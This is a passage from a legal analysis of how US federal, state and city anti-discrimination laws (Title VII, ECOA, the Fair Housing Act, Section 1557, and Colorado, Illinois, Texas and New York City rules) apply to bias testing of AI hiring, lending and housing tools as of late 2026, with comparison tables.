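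The Office's position is much less convincing as an account of the law in force. Title VII requires the employer to prove that a practice is job related, and a presumption in favour of ordinary requirements shifts much of that burden back to the applicant. The Office's examples of presumptively acceptable practices also include aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, the same requirements the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. The Office argues that the facts of *Griggs* showed at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Court did not base its decision on that risk.

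The Office's treatment of the alternative practice has a similar problem. Title VII ties that concept to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*, but the Office cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective. It can also point to a 1988 plurality opinion that treated cost as relevant. The Office also does not discuss Title VII's exception for decision processes whose elements cannot be separated, which a plaintiff challenging a ranking model would probably use to get past the causation limit.

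The executive branch has long treated the Office's opinions as binding, but courts do not have to follow them. The Justice Department assured businesses in its press release that they can use tests and background checks "without fear of violating Title VII" merely because outcomes differ between groups. That assurance is a fair guide to what the EEOC will do, especially since Lucas welcomed the opinion, but it does not protect businesses from private lawsuits.

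On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general took the opposite position, issuing guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in employment, housing, lending, education and health care, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). Their guidance does not bind courts either, but they can bring cases under their own states' laws.

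### The Uniform Guidelines and the right to sue an employer

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted jointly in 1978, are the source of many items in American hiring tools, including the four-fifths rule. The guidelines treat any selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. The employer can do this by showing that scores predict job performance (criterion-related validity), that the test samples the work itself (content validity), or that it measures a trait that matters for the job (construct validity).

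The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for the first method, 19 for the second and 25 for the third. It concluded that the Guidelines demand far more than Title VII does and wrongly make the employer find the cause of a disparity. The complaint about complexity is reasonable, because a small company that buys a CV screener would struggle to document 34 items about a model it did not build.

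The Guidelines were still in force when the Office wrote. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review. A proposal under review does not change the regulation, so a tool can still cite the Guidelines, but it should give the date and their status. Because other agencies adopted them, a tool should also check whether any withdrawal covers every agency's version.

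If the rescission becomes final, the documentation lists and the four-fifths rule lose their main federal source. The employer still bears the burden of showing job relatedness, because the statute imposes it. A validation study would still be good evidence of job relatedness, even if no agency prescribed its format.

The EEOC has also voted to rescind its enforcement guidance on arrest and conviction records. A vendor whose tool warns against blanket exclusions of people with a criminal record can keep the warning, because these exclusions can still lead to disparate-impact claims. But the vendor should delete the warning's reference to the EEOC guidance.

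A rejected applicant has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can go to court even if the agency declines to act. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a vendor whose software screens applicants could also be liable, as an agent of the employers that use it.

Age claims fall under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that statute in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left them alone because the Constitution treats age differently from race. In May 2025 the *Mobley* court let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The federal appeals court that covers Illinois, however, held in *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019) that outside job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute,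 although existing employees can. A test for age disparities therefore has more legal weight in Illinois when the employer uses the screener for promotions than for outside hiring.

### Credit: the end of the effects test in Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids creditors from discriminating against applicants on grounds that include race, sex, marital status and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, and other agencies share the enforcement. For decades Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral lending rule could be unlawful because of its results.

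The CFPB published a final rule on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule removes the effects test from Regulation B and states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants to focus on statements of intent to discriminate, and it restricts special purpose credit programs. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the Bureau had never taken this position on disparate impact in the statute's roughly 50-year history. The Bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

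The legal argument against disparate-impact claims under ECOA is based on the statute's wording. Title VII forbids certain practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids a seller or landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling. The Supreme Court has treated such phrases as signs that Congress cared about results as well as motives. ECOA forbids discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected ground and has no comparable phrase. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* reports that the CFPB also pointed out that the Court has never held that disparate-impact claims are available under every antidiscrimination statute.

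This argument is stronger than the one the Office of Legal Counsel made about Title VII, because Congress never wrote a disparate-impact procedure into ECOA. There are still good replies. The old Regulation B explained that Congress intended a *Griggs*-style effects test to apply to lenders, and Congress amended ECOA more than once without rejecting that explanation. The Supreme Court has also accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's home-finance section, which is worded more like ECOA.

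Courts will have to settle the point. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts over all three changes, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. This is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

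Rouzer, whose organisation represents the plaintiffs, cites evidence that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of colour more often, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Such figures are not enough to tell whether the cause is prejudice or a neutral rule that the comparison left out. That uncertainty helps explain why the plaintiffs want the effects test back, since intentional discrimination is much harder to prove when nobody can see the lender's reasons.

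Applicants can still sue under ECOA despite the rule. Someone refused a car loan can still argue that the statute itself covers disparate impact, and a court would decide the question without deferring to the CFPB. But ECOA also protects a creditor that conforms in good faith to an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender would surely invoke this protection for a loan it refused in August 2026. The applicant might reply that the rule only denies one kind of liability, so the lender has nothing to conform to.

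Lenders have some reason to keep testing anyway. A variable that a developer chose as a stand-in for race is still evidence of disparate treatment, and comparing approval rates is one way to find it. The law could also change again, through the pending suits or under a later administration. And the rule does not remove liability for home loans, which the Fair Housing Act also covers. A bank that uses one scoring model for car loans and mortgages could therefore have the same disparity in both but face a well-established disparate-impact claim only for the mortgages.

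### Housing: a Supreme Court decision that the agency cannot repeal

The Fair Housing Act covers race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. HUD administers it, and people who believe a landlord or lender has discriminated against them can sue without first going to HUD.

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that disparate-impact claims are available under the Fair Housing Act. A Dallas organisation had complained that a state agency approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court said that a statistical disparity is not enough by itself. The plaintiff must show that the defendant's policy caused it, and the defendant must have room to explain the valid interest that the policy serves. The trial court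 later dismissed the Dallas case because the organisation had not shown causation.

HUD's regulation at 24 CFR 100.500 is more detailed and has three steps much like those of Title VII. It lets a plaintiff challenge a practice that will predictably cause a discriminatory effect, and it requires the defendant to prove that the practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest. It also covers practices that perpetuate segregation. HUD adopted the regulation in 2013 and replaced it in 2020, but a court suspended the replacement, and HUD reinstated the 2013 version in 2023.

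On 14 January 2026, HUD proposed to remove the regulation and leave disparate impact to the courts. It argued that the text no longer reflects current case law. It also relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves and may not simply defer to an agency. HUD concluded that its regulation carries no special weight and that removing it would not affect anyone's rights or obligations.

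The argument from *Loper Bright* is sound, but it applies equally to agencies that reject disparate impact. If courts owe no deference to HUD's reading of the Fair Housing Act, they also owe none to the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

HUD's claim that the removal would change nothing is harder to accept. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, points out that courts would have to decide when disparate impact claims are viable without the regulation's burden-shifting test. Different courts could then ask for different evidence, making it harder for a national vendor to design one test. The National Low Income Housing Coalition, in its *Memo to Members*, objects that HUD did not explain why it was dropping the language on segregation. It also criticises the 30-day comment period, which is half HUD's usual minimum.

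HUD had not finalized its January proposal when it reopened the comment period in August to add changes under another statute. Comments closed on 9 October 2026, according to Williams (2026) in *Memo to Members*. A tool that cites 24 CFR 100.500 should therefore mark it as a regulation HUD has proposed to repeal, and users should check for a final rule before relying on the regulation.

HUD's enforcement has changed faster than its regulation. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, written for landlords, reports that HUD will prioritize claims of intentional discrimination and has revoked guidance it considers inconsistent with the Fair Housing Act. HUD may therefore take no action against an Illinois landlord who rejects every applicant with an old eviction record. But if that rule excludes far more Black applicants than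 white ones, a rejected applicant can still sue under *Inclusive Communities*.

Companies that supply tenant scores face the same legal risk. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a federal court in Massachusetts allowed a disparate-impact claim against a screening company to proceed in 2023, and the company settled the following year. The test for unintended disparity therefore remains legally useful to vendors of tenant-screening software, whatever HUD does with its regulation.

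### Federal funding: where the regulation did most of the work

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. It covers most public schools, transport agencies and police departments, and many hospitals. The Supreme Court has held that the statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. For decades, however, agency regulations also prohibited recipients from using methods with a discriminatory effect.

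In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the Title VI disparate-impact regulations. That left enforcement almost entirely to the federal agencies. If an agency repeals its regulation, no one can bring a disparate-impact case over the funding it provides. In housing, by contrast, tenants can bring disparate-impact suits themselves, without HUD.

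The Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact provisions in its Title VI regulation on 10 December 2025, and the repeal is final. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its own disparate-impact provisions, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July, the Education Department stopped treating unintended effects as grounds for finding a school policy discriminatory, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports.

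HUD issued a supplementary proposal on 10 August 2026 to make the same change to its Title VI regulation. HUD (2026) argues that *Sandoval* and *Loper Bright* together rule out a regulation that forbids what the statute permits. It acknowledges that *Sandoval* decided only who may sue. But the *Sandoval* majority also said the regulations were in "considerable tension" with the Court's earlier decisions, so HUD's position has better support under Title VI than under the Fair Housing Act.

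HUD also objects that the risk of liability pushes recipients to test their outcomes by race, because they may not know of an unintended disparity until they investigate. HUD fears that they will then correct those outcomes by race. The Office of Legal Counsel makes a similar point about employers.

Neither document makes the comparison unlawful. The Office expressly allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, which requires calculating them. It warns about what an organisation does with the results, because even a neutral change can count as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A vendor can therefore keep the comparison in its tool for American customers, but should separate it from any automatic correction.

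Each agency's repeal of its Title VI disparate-impact rule covers only the money that agency distributes. A police department that uses a Justice Department grant for a risk-scoring system no longer faces such a rule for that grant. A public housing authority with HUD funds still faces one until HUD completes its repeal, and the Fair Housing Act will continue to apply afterwards.

### Health care: a duty that starts from the inputs

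Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it. In May 2024, HHS issued a rule on "patient care decision support tools", which include any automated or manual tool that a provider uses to support clinical decisions, such as a sepsis risk score or a paper flowchart.

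As HHS issued it, 45 CFR 92.210 prohibits hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through their use of patient care decision support tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. These two duties to make reasonable efforts applied from 1 May 2025. They fall on the organisation that uses the tool, although a hospital would often need information from the vendor to comply.

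HHS had in mind tools like the older formulas for kidney function, some of which adjusted the result if the patient was Black. This could make the patient's kidneys appear healthier and delay a referral. A hospital that still used such a formula would have to identify it and deal with the risk. The rule does not require the hospital to remove every variable of this kind, since age and sex are often medically relevant.

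A model that has no protected characteristics as inputs can fall outside the duty to identify and mitigate. Suppose a hospital ranks patients for extra care by their predicted medical costs. If Black patients have had less access to treatment, their past costs will understate their needs, and the model may rank them too low. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but a staff member who only searched the input list for "race" would miss the problem. Testing the model's outcomes would be more likely to reveal it.

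Section 1557 incorporates older civil rights statutes, including Title VI, and several courts have held that those statutes' limits also apply to it. On that view, *Sandoval* would prevent a patient from suing over an unintended racial disparity, though HHS could still act.

HHS could also repeal the regulation. Executive Order 14281 directs HHS and every other agency to review rules that impose disparate-impact liability. The duty to examine inputs is not a disparate-impact test in the usual sense, but HHS could remove it along with provisions that are. A hospital should check the current text of section 92.210 and of HHS's separate Title VI regulation before treating the duties in either as binding.

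While section 92.210 remains in force, a European tool may fit American health care better than it fits American hiring, because the section, unlike Title VII, requires someone to examine the model's inputs. The vendor would have to assign the AI Act item on examining data for bias to the hospital, limit it to clinical tools and use Section 1557's list of grounds.

### The same criterion in each sector

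Of these laws, only the health rule expressly requires a private company to test for unintended disparity. The table therefore shows the law under which such a disparity can lead to liability, or why it no longer does. It leaves out state law, which can restore a duty that federal law no longer imposes.

| Sector | Source of duty | Transfer outcome for "test for unintended disparity" |
|---|---|---|
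| Employment: race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Title VII and *Griggs*; the Uniform Guidelines were still in force in October 2026 | Applies with changed settings |
| Employment: age | Age Discrimination in Employment Act and *Smith v. City of Jackson* | In Illinois, applies with changed settings for existing employees; useful only as internal evidence for outside applicants |
| Credit other than home loans | ECOA; Regulation B has rejected disparate impact since 21 July 2026, and two suits challenge the change | Useful only as internal evidence, unless a court restores the effects test |
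| Housing, including home loans | Fair Housing Act and *Inclusive Communities*; HUD has proposed to repeal its regulation | Applies with changed settings |
| Programmes with Justice, Transportation or Education Department funds | Title VI, which now covers only intentional discrimination for these funds | Useful only as internal evidence |
| Programmes with HUD funds | HUD's Title VI regulation, which HUD proposed to narrow in August 2026 | Applies with changed settings until a repeal takes effect |
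| Clinical decisions in federally funded health care | Section 1557 and 45 CFR 92.210, as issued in May 2024 | Applies with changed settings, with a review of inputs added; confirm that the rule is still in force |

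## Checking which US state and city rules apply

A criterion that has lost its federal basis may still have one in state law. States have their own civil rights statutes, agencies and courts, and a federal agency's decision to stop bringing disparate-impact cases does not prevent state agencies from bringing them. Title VII preserves state law on employment discrimination, unless that law requires or permits something Title VII forbids. Illinois can therefore hold an employer liable for a disparate impact that the EEOC does not pursue, but it could not order the employer to use a lower cut-off score for one racial group.

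States have used this freedom differently. Illinois now holds employers responsible for the effects of their AI on protected groups, while Texas limits its AI law to intentional discrimination. Colorado passed the country's most ambitious anti-bias duties but repealed them before they took effect.

### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the closest American counterpart to the EU's AI Act, since it covered "high-risk" systems in employment, housing, credit, insurance and several other fields. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the Colorado law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people on a protected ground. Because the definition included impact, discrimination did not have to be intentional to count. Deployers also had to run a risk management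 programme and assess each system's impact every year.

A European tool would have transferred well to Colorado, because its items on identifying risks and examining data would have helped to show reasonable care. Under Title VII, those items serve only as internal evidence.

Colorado began to retreat from the Act before anyone sued. Industry disliked the Act, and Polis had doubts about it from the day he signed it. The legislature moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). In March 2026, Polis released a framework that dropped bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and relied mainly on notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

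### xAI's lawsuit and the stay

On 9 April 2026, xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. It brought six constitutional claims. One of its main complaints was that the Act would force developers to build the state's views on subjects such as racial justice into their models. The United States joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, which Bloomberg Government describes as the Trump administration's first move in court against a state AI law.

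The Justice Department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits how states may classify people by race or sex. In its complaint, quoted on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* page, the Department argued that fear of liability pushes companies to balance outcomes by group. In Colorado, it argued, the pressure would come from the duty to monitor a system's outputs and correct them even if no court had found them unlawful, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Six weeks later, the Office of Legal Counsel made the same argument about fear of liability against Title VII.

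The Act did not require equal outcomes, though the temptation the argument describes is real. A deployer could have responded to a disparity by justifying the variable behind it, or by dropping a variable that predicted nothing. The Department also attacked an exemption for uses that "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The exemption is easier to attack because the state openly treated one motive for group-conscious decisions as acceptable. But it covered only efforts to expand a pool of applicants or customers, and would not have let an employer pick the final hires by race.

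No court has ruled on any of this. On 27 April, a magistrate judge granted a stay that both sides had agreed to. It bars the attorney general from investigating or enforcing the Act over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction. xAI has yet to file that motion. The order also covers any replacement for the Act that the legislature enacted in the same session.

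### What SB 26-189 kept and dropped

Governor Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the state's AI Act, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. It also does not define algorithmic discrimination.

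The new Act covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to employment, housing, credit and similar opportunities. This includes CV screeners, because ranking applicants is one way an output can affect a decision, but not tools that only organise information for a human reader. The European Commission similarly distinguishes a tool that produces a shortlist from a searchable database of CVs.

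A vendor must tell its customers what the system is for, what categories of data it was trained on, where it should not be used and how a person should review its output. An employer must give applicants notice that it uses the technology. If the employer rejects someone, it has thirty days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The applicant can then ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data and for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

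None of these duties requires anyone to compare groups. An applicant whose apprenticeship the screener recorded incorrectly could get the mistake corrected, but a woman who lost out because the model gives heavy weight to uninterrupted employment would find no errors in her file. She would need to see other people's results to know she had grounds for a complaint.

The Colorado General Assembly stated that developers and deployers can both be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, with fault divided between them. A developer can be liable when a customer uses the system as the developer intended, and a contract cannot make the customer cover the developer's share. A vendor that sells a screening tool in Colorado therefore has a financial reason to keep comparing selection rates, even though no one can fine it for not doing so. Whether an unintended disparity is enough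 for liability depends on the older laws, which the Colorado Act does not change.

Some sectors follow different rules. Insurers covered by a separate Colorado statute on algorithms and unfair discrimination count as complying with the new Act in their insurance business, so a bias criterion still has a direct legal basis in insurance. Most of the Act does not apply to hospitals and other bodies covered by federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. A Denver hospital would have to notify the nurses it screens for jobs, but would have to give its patients only a general notice about advanced technologies.

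### Where Colorado's rules and enforcement stand

The attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures and human review by 1 January 2027. He filed a proposal on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. A revised draft followed on 6 October, but he had apparently not adopted final rules by early December. Davis Polk treats the start date as conditional on the rules being ready, but the Act's effective-date section contains no such condition.

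*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to the October draft. One rule presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that a recruiter who independently reached the same conclusion would trigger the presumption, though the employer could rebut it with evidence of the independent review. The presumption seems reasonable, since only the employer knows how its recruiters work.

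A less noticed part of the draft, which may matter more for fairness, treats an applicant's final score or rank as personal data that the employer must hand over on request. Rejected applicants could then pool their scores and look for a pattern, which they can rarely do before they sue. The Chamber wants to limit this right to the categories of data behind the score, and wants at least twelve months before the rules apply. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations have asked for stronger rules.

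Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's own duties. Until 2030, he must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks it can be corrected, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. He has also said that he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

The April stay is a bigger obstacle. On any sensible reading it covers SB 26-189, and xAI has 28 days after the final rules to file its motion. The Act could therefore apply for months before the attorney general may act on a violation, and the stay's wording seems to permanently bar enforcement against violations from that period. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the rewrite may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot. The stay would presumably end if xAI dropped the case, but the docket showed no sign of that by mid-November. Someone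 with a discrimination claim under older Colorado law does not have to wait for the rules or the lawsuit.

### Illinois and California

Illinois House Bill 3773 has applied since 1 January 2026. It amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general civil rights law, so employers with a single employee in the state can fall under it. An employer violates the Act if it uses AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion or other employment decisions in a way that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination on a protected ground. The employer must also give notice that it uses AI for these purposes. The Illinois Department of Human Rights circulated draft rules on the notice in December 2025, and a vendor should check whether they are now final.

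An assessor in Illinois has to show what the system does to protected groups, but the new provision in the state's Human Rights Act does not require a test, name a metric or set a pass mark. It also does not mention job relatedness, so it is unclear whether an employer can justify an effect on those grounds. Illinois courts often follow federal law when they interpret the Act, so an employer would argue that the Title VII defence applies. The provision covers recruitment but refers to "employees", which leaves some doubt about whether it protects applicants, though it would make little sense to regulate hiring and leave them out.

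The same provision forbids employers to use ZIP codes "as a proxy" for protected classes. A screening tool might use ZIP codes to favour applicants who live near a warehouse because they tend to stay longer. The vendor could say that the ZIP code measures commuting distance, but in a city as segregated as Chicago it may still sort applicants by race. No one yet knows whether the ban requires proof that someone chose ZIP codes for that purpose. Using actual travel time instead would avoid the literal ban, but any racial effect would remain.

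California describes good evidence in more detail. Its Civil Rights Council's regulations on automated decision systems in employment, which took effect on 1 October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law, including disparate impact, to such systems. They also make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or a defence. The quality, recency, scope and results of the testing are relevant too, as is the employer's response to the results.

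This is almost a duty to test. An employer in Los Angeles that relied on the vendor's two-year-old German figures would have some evidence, but a court could give it little weight because it concerns other applicants and perhaps an older model. Employers must also keep the system's data for four years, so the vendor's European retention schedule may be too short.

Separate California rules under the state's privacy law take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's Act. The California rules cover only technology that makes decisions without real human involvement, and only businesses above certain size or data thresholds. These businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. In hiring, they don't have to offer either option if they use the system solely to assess ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without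 unlawful discrimination. A business relying on this exception would want a validity study and a group comparison on file.

### Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which also took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent. An assessor therefore has to show why the developer made its choices, which selection rates alone cannot establish.

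Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the state's Act, and must first give a company 60 days to correct the problem. The attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring. An EU AI Act technical file covers similar information, so some European paperwork may be more useful in Texas than in states with stricter fairness rules. The Texas Act also offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own testing, or through internal review under a recognised risk management framework.

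Texas law still allows disparate-impact claims in hiring. Chapter 21 of the Texas Labor Code, the state's older employment discrimination law, has a disparate-impact provision modelled on Title VII. It covers race, color, sex, national origin, religion and disability, and for age claims it follows the courts' reading of the federal age statute. The Texas AI law leaves Chapter 21 in place, so a rejected applicant can rely on it even if the attorney general has no case under the AI law.

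### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, relies on disclosure. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit with the impact ratios, which compare each group's success rate with that of the group with the highest rate. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability.

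The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 for Black women and comply fully, although the women's lawyers could use that figure as evidence in a Title VII claim. An assessor has to show that someone independent did the calculation and that the public can see it.

Few employers seem to publish the required documents. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for them, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

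The 95% of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law, which applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the tool's output outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that description. A website without an audit could belong to an employer that ignores the law, one that uses no such tool, or one whose lawyers have decided that its recruiters have the final say. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The published ratios are also a poor sample, since employers with bad results have the most reason to decide that the law does not cover them.

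The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about such tools, which is unsurprising given that the city's helpline staff sent 75% of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place. The audit is better evidence of non-compliance than the student survey, though the cases its auditors found are only potential ones.

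Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. Auditors struggled to get data from vendors and employers, and disagreed about who counts as an independent auditor. The researchers concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. A vendor can still use the city's template for its own tests, but the presence or absence of a published audit does not prove that a tool is fair or unfair.

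### State agencies that kept disparate impact

States can move directly against federal policy, as New Jersey did in December 2025. That month, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact provisions under Title VI, while New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed disparate-impact rules under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The New Jersey rules apply to employment, housing, credit and other fields, and they expressly address automated tools. A vendor that dropped its disparity test because of the federal repeal would have to restore it for customers in New Jersey.

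Massachusetts has enforced its law against Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its underwriting model for disparate impact, and that the model's use of the average default rate at an applicant's college disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement required Earnest to introduce governance and testing for its models.

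A settlement does not bind other lenders, and this one predates the CFPB's rejection of disparate impact under ECOA. But Campbell relied on both ECOA and the state's consumer protection law, and the CFPB cannot repeal state law. For a lender in Boston, "test for unintended disparity" should therefore be reclassified from internal evidence to a criterion that applies with changed settings.

### Executive Order 14365 and Congress

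President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to reduce the number of state AI laws. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and it directs the Commerce Department to identify those it considers onerous. The order is also meant to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws identified this way. It singles out Colorado's 2024 Act, on the theory that a ban on algorithmic discrimination may force models to give false results. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* links the Justice Department's intervention in the xAI case to this order.

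Like Executive Order 14281, this order only instructs federal officials. Under the Constitution, a federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, and so can a regulation issued under powers Congress gave an agency, but a president's policy preference does not. An employer in Chicago therefore could not defend itself against a claim under HB 3773 by citing the order. The administration could, however, challenge the Illinois law, which also bases liability on effects, with the equal protection argument from the Colorado case.

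Congress could settle the matter by statute but does not appear to have done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The administration published a legislative framework in March 2026. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan was still telling companies to prepare for the Colorado and California rules in January. A tool should treat state laws as valid until a court or Congress removes them, and record the date someone last checked.

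### The CV screener in Illinois and in Texas

Suppose again that an employer interviews 30% of the men who apply and 18% of the women, because the screener rewards uninterrupted employment. In Illinois, a rejected woman can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights based on the screener's effect on women. The Office of Legal Counsel's narrow reading of Title VII does not bind that department or Illinois courts.

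State law also affects the age comparison. Outside applicants in Illinois cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age statute, but the state's Human Rights Act protects people aged 40 and over, and HB 3773 expressly covers recruitment and hiring. On a natural reading, the comparison is now legally relevant for applicants as well as employees.

In Texas, the figures alone would not support a case under the state's AI Act. The woman could still sue under Title VII or Chapter 21, so the vendor should keep the test. Its lawyers may worry that a record of the disparity would prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the US Supreme Court distinguished between choosing a rule because of its effect on a group and keeping it despite that effect. If Texas courts apply the same distinction, a record that the vendor found the gap and looked for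 its cause should help the vendor more than it hurts.

Another state's rules may also apply, depending on where the job and the applicant are. Starting in January, an Illinois employer that does business in Colorado and considers a Colorado resident for a remote job may have to give that applicant the notices Colorado requires. The table covers only cases where the employer, the job and the applicant are all in the same state.

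| Criterion | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Give no applicant a lower score because of sex or ethnic origin | Applies unchanged | Applies unchanged |
| Test for unintended disparity by race or sex | Applies with changed settings, under HB 3773 and Title VII | Applies with changed settings, under Title VII and Chapter 21 |
| Test for unintended disparity by age among outside applicants | Applies with changed settings, on a natural reading of HB 3773 | Useful only as internal evidence, unless the courts accept such claims under the federal age statute |
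| Check inputs for proxies | Applies with changed settings; check ZIP codes in particular | Applies with changed settings; record why the developer chose each variable |
| Tell applicants that AI ranks them | Applies with changed settings; check the state's rules on notice | Does not apply to a private employer |
| Document purpose, tests and known limitations | Useful only as internal evidence | Useful only as internal evidence, but could answer the attorney general's questions or support a defence |

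## Choosing the groups to compare and obtaining data about them

In both the EU and the United States, the protected grounds (the characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination) depend on whether the system affects a job, a loan or a home. The vendor therefore has to choose its groups separately for each product and place, and then find out whether it is legal to collect the data needed to compare them.

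### The grounds that apply to each kind of decision

Most of the EU list comes from four directives. Directive 2000/43/EC forbids discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin at work and in education, health care, housing and other services. Two directives on sex discrimination cover work and most services. Directive 2000/78/EC covers the other EU grounds in the table below and applies only to work and training.

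The table compares these directives with the main federal laws: Title VII and the age and disability statutes for employment, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for credit, and the Fair Housing Act for housing. National and state laws often add protected grounds.

| Ground | EU directives: work | EU directives: services | US employment | US credit | US housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
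| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
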